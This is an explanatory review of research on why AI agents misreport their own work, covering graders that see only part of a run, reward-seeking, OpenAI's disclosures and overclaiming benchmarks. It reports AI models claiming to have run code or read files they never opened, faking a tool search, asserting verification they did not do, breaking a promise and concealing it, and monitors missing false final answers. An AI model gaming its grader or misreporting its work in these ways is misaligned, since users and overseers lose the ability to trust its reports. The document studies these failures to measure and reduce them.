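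Scoring more of the conversation doesn't automatically make a model more honest either. In the risky-advice environment that Williams and colleagues built, training also used ratings from later in the conversation. Simulated users who took the risk reported enjoying it and rated the following replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to encourage users to take it. In the backup example, a simulated owner who believes that everything works would thank the assistant and leave. A judge scoring engagement would find nothing wrong with that conversation, but a task score based on a check for the photos would reveal the problem.

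### Testing whether graders that miss earlier turns train contradictions

Williams and colleagues hide a tool result from the user, Liang and colleagues vary whether the customer learns the outcome, and Wu and colleagues vary how far ahead the grader looks. None of these three experiments trains one policy on final replies and another on full conversations and then counts contradictions or dropped caveats. They support the narrower conclusion that policies can learn to exploit a rater's ignorance of a fact, and that giving the rater that fact can remove much of the incentive. The same may happen when the missing fact is a failure reported two turns earlier, but that is an inference.

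A direct test could use many tasks like the backup example, in which something fails in turn two and the assistant sometimes fixes it by turn four. Researchers would train the same starting model with the same judge, changing only whether the judge receives the last reply, the last 400 tokens or the whole conversation. The test needs tasks where the fix succeeds because, without them, a policy that repeated every old warning would look honest.

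Counting contradictions alone could be misleading. Suppose the assistant reports 90 of 100 failures in turn two and contradicts 40 of those reports in turn four. After training with the whole conversation, it might report only 30 failures and contradict none, so the owner would hear about far fewer failures. The researchers would also have to count how many failures the assistant initially reported and how many unresolved ones it still mentioned at the end.

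Hiding earlier turns from the reward model might also have little effect. The policy can still read its own report from turn two, and its earlier training may have given it a strong tendency to stay consistent with what it has written. If the policy rarely contradicts itself during training, scoring only the last reply might not weaken that tendency.

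## OpenAI's reasoning models and their false claims about their own actions

In the booking experiment, a chatbot with simulated users and a tool that never worked learned to confirm reservations it hadn't made. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have made similar false claims to real ChatGPT users. OpenAI has named the reward as one cause. Outsiders can't rerun the training, so they rely on what OpenAI publishes and on tests of the models.

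### Code the model never ran

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code and used tools that it did not have. One cause Transluce proposed was that the system discards the model's reasoning between turns.

Suppose a user asks for a large prime number. The model tries some candidates in its reasoning and gives one of them. The user then asks how it checked the number, but the model can now see only the conversation, not its earlier reasoning. An accurate reply would be that it can no longer tell how it found the number. "I ran a primality test in Python" sounds more helpful, and a grader that sees only the conversation can't tell that it's false. The reward influences whether the model learns to make up a story or admit that it doesn't know.

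Halstead and Westover describe a false claim that o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, made in the same turn as the work, so discarded reasoning can't explain it. They asked the model for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Language models sometimes claim to have done a task that is beyond them, and it can be hard to tell whether they are hallucinating, trying to please the user or deceiving on purpose. Halstead and Westover argue that with certain difficult requests, a reasoning model's chain of thought often reveals intentional deception. They suggest that this might result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules, but they also propose other hypotheses and experiments to tell them apart.

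### What OpenAI has disclosed about its graders

OpenAI gave its own explanation for such false claims in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick a fallible grader, because an attempt that looks successful earns a high reward. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and on tasks with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

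This explanation attributes the false claims to the reward, but the grader may have had all the relevant evidence. The judge in the booking experiment could see the failed tool call and still accepted many evasive replies.

Impossible tasks help catch false claims of success whether or not the grader sees the tool log, because the designers know in advance that any such claim is false. But this works only on tasks known to be impossible, and a model could learn to recognise them and still bluff on others.

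OpenAI's later reports add little about the graders. The training sections of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describe reinforcement learning in the same few sentences. They say that the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, but not what the graders receive as input.

OpenAI accidentally showed some of its graders the chain of thought while training models that included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. So OpenAI presumably means to hide this reasoning from its graders, to keep models from learning to write reasoning that looks good but is less informative to a monitor.

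If such a grader saw the tool log, it could still catch a claim about a search that never happened, but it might miss doubts that appeared only in the reasoning. Public information about OpenAI's graders therefore suggests that they can miss such doubts, but it doesn't show whether they could have caught o3's claims about running code.

### A web search that was only a sum

GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

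For example, a user might ask for the price of a train ticket, and the model might enter 2 + 2 into the browser tool and then answer from memory. If the reward depends only on whether the model called the tool, this run gets the same reward as one with a real search. The bug might have hidden the call's content from the grader, or it might have rewarded the call regardless of its content. Either would encourage calculator hacking, but in the second case, showing the grader more of the run would not help.

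Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could have found the problem before release. They took real conversations with an older model, from which OpenAI had removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and a grader counted the familiar kinds.

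OpenAI's researchers applied this audit to GPT-5.1 retrospectively and found calculator hacking. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 series. They treat the result as limited evidence that the audit works, because it is based on a single, fairly common behaviour.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6

Williams and colleagues also used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They finalized the forecasts in the table after the model's release but before looking at the real results. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

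| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 made false claims about tools in about one reply in 480, roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast made before this rate was measured, using GPT-5.4's replies to conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, was about as high. The increase therefore probably came from the new model or something in the set-up around it, such as its instructions or tools, rather than from a change in what people asked.

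OpenAI had used an earlier version of the simulation before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. Lying about tools became three times as common, but the absolute rate remained low, so whether this counts as a very significant increase depends on what OpenAI meant by the phrase.

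The graders that produced these rates were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, not the graders used to train the models. They labelled only the last reply in each conversation, and for deceptive behaviour they could also read the model's full reasoning. In a separate test on public conversations, Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the graders. The average error of the resulting forecasts rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The graders may still have judged individual replies less accurately without the reasoning, since missed cases and false alarms can partly cancel out in an overall rate.

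OpenAI compared simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, with simulated replies from GPT-5.5. It predicted that Sol would produce about 30% fewer cases of misrepresented work and 10% fewer of concealed uncertainty. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for testing many categories at once, so some of the changes it found may be due to chance.

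OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 simulation. That is encouraging, but the earlier forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. OpenAI has since changed the simulation considerably, but found that some of the simulation's errors were still too large to be noise.

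OpenAI's results for coding agents were worse. In a similar simulation on its own employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. Most misaligned behaviour was less serious, such as overstating confidence or success. In one internal case, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged it, the model found that the script had simply assigned the expected answer.

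OpenAI suspects that serious misbehaviour increased partly because the model is more persistent. This is a separate explanation from a fooled grader, but both could be true, because a grader that rewards finished tasks could train a model both to keep trying and to claim success when it fails.

### Monitors that see half the record

OpenAI also tests how well a monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, can detect misbehaviour when it sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. In the GPT-5.6 tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs. These monitors do not train the model, but the comparison shows how much misbehaviour a monitor can miss when it sees only part of a run.

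A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning can miss false claims in the final answer. Some tests give the model unreliable tools or coding tasks that it can't complete. In the cases the monitor missed, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable. It often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to disclose it. Its final answer, which the monitor didn't see, could still present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes, which made the same behaviour easier to catch.

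The test for promises to keep working after the conversation ended showed a similar pattern. In the two to five cases that remained at each setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often included a plan to avoid such a promise, but its final answer contained a subtle one. These cases were too few to measure how often a monitor would miss them.

These failures also make it harder to judge intent. A model's reasoning contains evidence of deception if the model planned it, but not if the model planned to be honest and then overclaimed. In the second case, the model may have learned to write confident endings without planning to mislead anyone.

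### Does the model follow what it thinks the grader wants?

Besides learning by trial and error, a model might work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and had access to versions of o3 from partway through its training.

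Reward-seeking is hard to test for because a model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader whenever the users and the grader prefer the same response. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one such trial, GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between the grader's preference and the user's, and followed the user's because it thought that was how to pass the test.

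Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. For each set of beliefs, they had a language model write thousands of documents, such as style guides, news articles and training manuals, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is a behaviour, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

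gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f),

where R is how often the model shows f. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority.

They needed the second authority because an earlier attempt without it had failed. When the documents described only one authority's preference, models assumed that other authorities shared it, so a model that began to write code in the grader's preferred style might have been trying to please its users.

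The first experiments used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

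They then tested cases where completing a task conflicts with honesty. In one coding test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often an early and a late checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
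|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as serious failures, but reasoned that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest refusal. It then made a promise and broke it without telling the supervisor. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports, beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint's honesty and a large effect on the late one's.

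The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The documents describing a grader that rewarded completion therefore changed little, while those describing one that rewarded honesty made broken promises rare. Ordinary training may have already taught the model to expect a reward for completion. The documents about honesty described situations much like the test, which may have made their effect larger than it would be in less similar situations. They also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably explains why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before in both conditions.

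Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three tests, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

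Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the trained one. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that these results match Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

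These results make it plausible that reinforcement learning taught o3 to pay attention to its graders, but they don't show that this training caused the false claims Transluce found. The checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the models OpenAI releases. The documents also described what the grader rewards, not what it can see. Another version of the experiment could keep the reward for honesty the same in every document and change only what the grader can see. One copy of the model would learn that the grader checks each report against the tool log, and another would learn that the grader reads only the final message. If the second copy made more false claims, that would show that the model takes advantage of what it believes the grader can't see.

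### A comparison OpenAI could extend

Changing a trained model's beliefs can't show what the original graders taught it. To find that out, OpenAI would have to retrain a model and change what the graders see, which it has shown it can do. After discovering that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought, OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably with the reasoning hidden, and compared the results, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

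The comparison measured how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, and the rerun did not change the score. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage. The result rules out a huge, easily measured effect, but Redwood argues that the comparison could have missed some plausible kinds of serious damage.

OpenAI could also count false claims about tools and unfinished work in the replies of both versions. This would show whether graders that can read the reasoning train a more honest model, at least for GPT-5.4 Instant. To find out whether missing tool logs explain claims like o3's, OpenAI would have to compare graders that see the logs with graders that don't, on tasks where the model is likely to claim work it hasn't done.

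## Agents' final reports compared with their transcripts

Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's models, but they can give a trained agent a task, keep the transcript and check the final report against it. Several groups did this in 2026 and found many cases where agents claimed work they had not done. The rates they report differ widely, partly because the groups count different things. None of the groups trained a model, so their results show how often agents misreport their work but not why.

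### Five file reviews that agents could have finished

In Smyth and colleagues' test, OverclaimBench, the agent has to review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. Each folder contains planted defects that a careful reviewer should report, but all the tools work and no files are missing.

| What the agent reviews | Files counted | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security of a billing service | 100 | 4, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
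| Set-up of a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| A payments service awaiting release | 221 | 4, including a batch command that checks permission only for the first account |
| A collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| A software team's list of pending work | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

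The study covered eight proprietary models, each in its developer's own coding tool, and four open-weight models, all in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts did not pressure the agents or hint at a test, but they asked each agent to say how it had scoped the review.

A program then measured what each agent had read. It counted a file as touched if a tool result included at least one line that appears in no other file. A file name alone did not count. This standard is lenient, since a search that returned one such line from a 500-line file would be enough.

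Agents touched every file in only 366 runs (32.1%). For the other 774, a judge model sorted the reports into three groups:

- **Overclaim (52.8%):** the agent explicitly claimed to have read files in full, and at least one of them was untouched.
- **Omission (27.5%):** the agent made no such claim but did not disclose the gap.
- **Admission (19.6%):** the agent said that its coverage was incomplete.

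In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. An omission can consist entirely of true statements, as when GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service but did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. In an admission, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap in its report.

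Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions together "misleading". The table shows how the models compare on their incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaim | Omission | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
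| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap. Penalising only explicit false claims might therefore make an agent vaguer without making it more candid. In the booking experiment, a second judge similarly stopped the false confirmations but let many evasive replies through.

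The judge could check a claim about coverage against the measured list of files, so it didn't need the transcript. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 774 runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, so the total number of misleading reports is more reliable than the separate counts of overclaims and omissions.

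The list can't show how thoroughly an agent read the files it touched. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it saw less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs in a run where it saw only 57% of the lines, and the benchmark does not count this as an overclaim. A stricter definition would presumably produce higher overclaim rates.

The rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse.

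### What the false reports concealed

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Agents with omissions missed 42.0%, and agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

The agents missed these defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence and only 1.8% of the others. The false claim did not cause the miss, but it left the user with no reason to look again, whereas a user who reads that 113 proofs are unchecked can have someone check them.

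Agents also missed defects that they had read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change, and then approved the proof. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the proof it was given.

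### Sharing the reading among subagents

An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other model instances that report back to it. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
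| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row follows from the two above it and is the most relevant to a user. Delegation reduced the number of misleading reviews because more reviews were complete. The reviews that remained incomplete were more likely to be misleading, but delegating may not have made the agents less honest. Agents that delegated may have completed the easier reviews, leaving a different mix of incomplete ones.

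The main agent may also not know what its subagents skipped. If a subagent says it read 50 files but opened only 40, the main agent could unknowingly repeat the false claim. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Tests that start with a failed tool

In OverclaimBench, the agent stops early even though it could continue. Other tests prevent the model from completing the task and check what it tells the user.

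In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which a tool has already failed. The model is given the user's request and a fixed record of the failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run, and only has to write the reply. Human annotators scored 3,600 replies that six models wrote under three sets of instructions. They counted a reply as false success if it claimed without support that an unavailable action, check or task had succeeded. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies were false successes.

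That average combines very different rates, depending on what the user asks for. In four-fifths of the tasks, the user puts some pressure on the model by expecting a particular answer, being in a hurry, demanding a choice or asking it to conceal the failure. For the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice, also high when the user wanted the failure concealed, and near zero in the neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks. The tasks differ in content as well as in pressure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

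Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, varied how visible the tool's failure was. The model had to look up a value, such as an account balance, in a fictional company's system, but the tool never returned a usable one. The main results come from 688 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output didn't support and included no warning, or if it declined to answer for an invented reason. With a prompt typical of deployed systems, 14.1% of replies were dishonest.

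None of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool returned "ok" but no usable data, the share of dishonest replies ranged from 3.5% when the output was cut off to 45.3% when the value was redacted. Some replies that count as fabrications would probably not fool the user, such as one that gives the account balance as "#Zx!!" because the tool returned that string.

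Both tests suggest that models usually report a failure honestly if it is clearly marked and the user doesn't push for a different answer. In OverclaimBench, no error message appears when an agent leaves 60 files unread, so the agent has to notice the omission itself. This may be one reason for the high rates, although the tests used different models and tasks.

Small changes to the instructions made a large difference in both tests. When Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, false success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%, and more replies were useful. When Sethi and colleagues had the model begin by stating whether the retrieval was OK or had failed, dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The models could therefore report these failures. But Sethi and colleagues' instruction also listed empty, redacted and unreadable results as failures,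 which may have helped the model recognise a failure as well as admit it. Neither test included tools that worked, so it is unclear how often the same instructions would lead a model to report a failure that hadn't happened.

Guo and colleagues (2026) also make tasks impossible in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, using broken tools, missing files and decoy sources. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, the agents concealed the obstacle and reported success.

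### Claims about the work and claims about the result

An agent can describe its work accurately and still be wrong about the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures errors about the result on existing benchmarks. It counts a claim of completion as a false success if the final state of the environment contradicts it. An agent that reads every file, makes a faulty repair and says the bug is fixed would count as a false success by this measure, but not as an overclaim in OverclaimBench. An agent that skips half of the files, still repairs the bug and claims to have read them all would count as an overclaim but not as a false success.

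False success is also hard for a judge to detect. Sethi and colleagues cite Advani's finding that no judge set-up reached an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Honest mistakes are particularly likely when agents control robots. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks. The agent sees camera images and readings from the robot, then ends the attempt and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the physical result, and the agent never learns the verdict. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%). Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failed attempts (34.2%) with the benchmark's own software and 11 of 41 (26.8%) with Claude Code.

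Many of the failed attempts reached a time or step limit before the agent could make any claim. If we leave these out, Opus 5 claimed success in 48% of its failed attempts with either software. Across the three configurations, agents reported failure after a success only twice. This imbalance looks like a bias towards good news, but it could also arise simply because an agent that wrongly thinks it has failed can keep trying, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded stops and reports.

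The main rates from the four tests therefore measure different things:

| Test | What goes wrong | What counts as false | Main rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews (OverclaimBench) | The agent leaves files untouched | A claim to have read them | 52.8% of incomplete reviews, or 35.9% of all reviews |
| Replies after a visible tool failure | A tool fails before the model writes | A claim that the action or task succeeded | 22.8% of replies |
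| Lookups that return nothing usable | The tool's output lacks the value | An unsupported value or an invented reason for refusing | 14.1% of replies |
| Robot tasks | The attempt fails, but the agent doesn't see the verdict | A claim that it succeeded | 15.0–34.2% of failed attempts |

Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.6% of the misalignment episodes. This is close to the 22.8% for visible tool failures, but it is a share of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, not of all sessions or replies.

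### Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking

Ryan Greenblatt described the same kind of behaviour in April 2026 in an essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He drew mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks that are hard to check. The agents skipped parts of a task, played down problems and said they had finished. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail and told him the task was done. When he later found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the agent knew the script had failed.

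Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking: trying, across many kinds of task, to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects a jumble of habits that did well in training, and does not think the agents are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging his work. He expects the main cause is poor grading on tasks that are hard to check. The parts the agents skipped were typically harder and couldn't easily be checked by a program. He tentatively guesses that training on such tasks rewarded agents for leaving out parts that might clearly fail and not mentioning the omission.

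He also found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed the instructions, it would usually admit at once that it hadn't. This shows that the agent had access to that information at least after he asked, but not that it was thinking about the gap when it wrote its report, since the question may have prompted it to check.

The essay is detailed, but it reports only Greenblatt's own experience, on tasks that he says make the problem more common. He couldn't see how Anthropic had trained the models, and he acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a particular case results from misaligned behaviour or a lack of ability.

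One commenter thought Greenblatt's essay understated the problem. The commenter argued that everything in it fits a model that does its best to get whatever training rewarded, so there was no need to suppose a mixture of subconscious drives. Greenblatt's examples can't settle this, because a model that pursues reward and one that merely has rewarded habits could write the same false report. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing what a model believes about its grader would be a better test.

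The other challenge was that AI systems might make mistakes on hard problems despite trying their best. The commenter thought this could be the more serious safety problem because the mistakes would be harder to notice. Such a system might produce solutions that look right both to people and to itself. If so, better incentives would not be enough to make its reports reliable.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He expected it to last longest where checking is hardest. But in OverclaimBench, every model tested made false claims about opening files, which a simple program can check. Difficulty of checking can't fully explain those claims, unless the developers' graders didn't perform this easy check.

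### Three explanations for overclaiming

Stopping early and misreporting the result may have separate causes. Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that training with short time limits can teach agents to finish early even when they have steps left. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of room for more text, and suggests that it may have learned this from a length penalty or the risk of being cut off. Such training could explain why an agent leaves files unread, but the agent could still report that it hadn't read them.

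Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the false reports but did not test either by training. The first is that **the graders could not tell claimed completion from real completion**. A grader that reads only the brief may well prefer one that claims full coverage to one that admits to 60 unread files, so training would penalise the admission. This would be an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation for o3's false claims about its actions. The incentive to make false claims should grow with the number of files, because reading 519 files takes far more work than reading five, while claiming to have read them takes no more.

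In the second explanation, **the agent's claim to have finished was always true in training**. If the reviews in training were short enough, the agent would have read every file every time, so even a grader with the full transcript would never have seen a false "I read all the files" to penalise. The agent might have learned to end every review with that sentence, whether or not it was true. The mistake would appear only when someone gave it a folder too tedious to finish. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

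To fix the problem, OpenAI trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This may fit the second explanation, since the models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they stopped halfway through a possible one. But there is no version of GPT-5.6 without this training for comparison, so the training may still have lowered the rate.

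The third explanation is that the agent was **simply mistaken about what it had read**. It could have lost track during a long run, treated a search across a folder as a review of every file, or trusted a subagent's summary. The model that silently corrected a faulty proof may have believed it had checked every step.

Simple miscounting can't explain most of the overclaims. If agents were losing count, they should claim full coverage more often when only a few files are left unread. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were also no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete, although the comparison covered only three models in each family. Agents could still be making a different error, writing their summaries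 from the instructions they received without checking what they had done.

### Evidence that would separate them

To test whether an agent overclaims by mistake, researchers could show it a list of the files it hasn't touched just before it writes its report. Most of the false claims should disappear if the agent didn't know it had skipped those files, but many should remain if it has learned to claim completion regardless. The list might also prompt the agent to be honest, so a second group of agents should get only a reminder to report their coverage accurately.

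Telling the two training explanations apart would require training. Researchers could train three copies of a model on file reviews and then test them all on long ones:

| Training for each copy | If overclaiming needs graders that can't tell | If it is enough that the two never come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Short reviews that it always finishes; grader sees the report and the files read | few false claims | many false claims |
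| Long reviews that it often leaves unfinished; grader sees only the report | many false claims | many false claims |
| Long reviews that it often leaves unfinished; grader sees the report and the files read | few false claims | few false claims |

The first copy is the informative one, because its grader had all the evidence but was never shown a false claim. The starting model should have had no reinforcement learning on agent tasks, or it might already overclaim. The third copy might also learn to keep better track of its files, so a low rate of false claims there would not rule out plain error.

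Without training anything new, developers could run a program like the one in OverclaimBench on training transcripts they may already have stored. They could count the reports that falsely claim the agent read certain files, and look up the rewards those reports received. Many such reports with high rewards would support the first explanation. If there were almost none, even though the agents often had long reviews to do in training, neither of the two training explanations would fit well. If there were almost none because the reviews were short and the agents always finished them, the second explanation would be more likely.

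## Giving the grader the evidence, and where that falls short

If agents learn to make false reports because graders can't check them, developers could start by showing the grader the whole run. They could also reward agents for admitting failure. AI companies still need a remedy. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes this explanation from the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

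### Judges that read the whole run

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent runs for measuring how well graders use a full transcript. Both runs in a pair start from the same request and tools, and the grader picks the better one. The grader receives the tool descriptions, the conversation, and the agent's thoughts, tool calls and tool results. Most of the runs are ordinary attempts by agents. Wang and colleagues made the others by planting errors, sometimes changing what the agent wrote but not the tool results.

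Language models supplied the labels, and two people independently judged a sample of 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.71 on planning tasks to 0.86 on safety refusals, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that some of the graders got right. Guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Hard planning over several turns | Recovery from errors | Safety refusals | Unsuitable or missing tools | Average over all seven groups |
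|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 (judge) | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (reward model) | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
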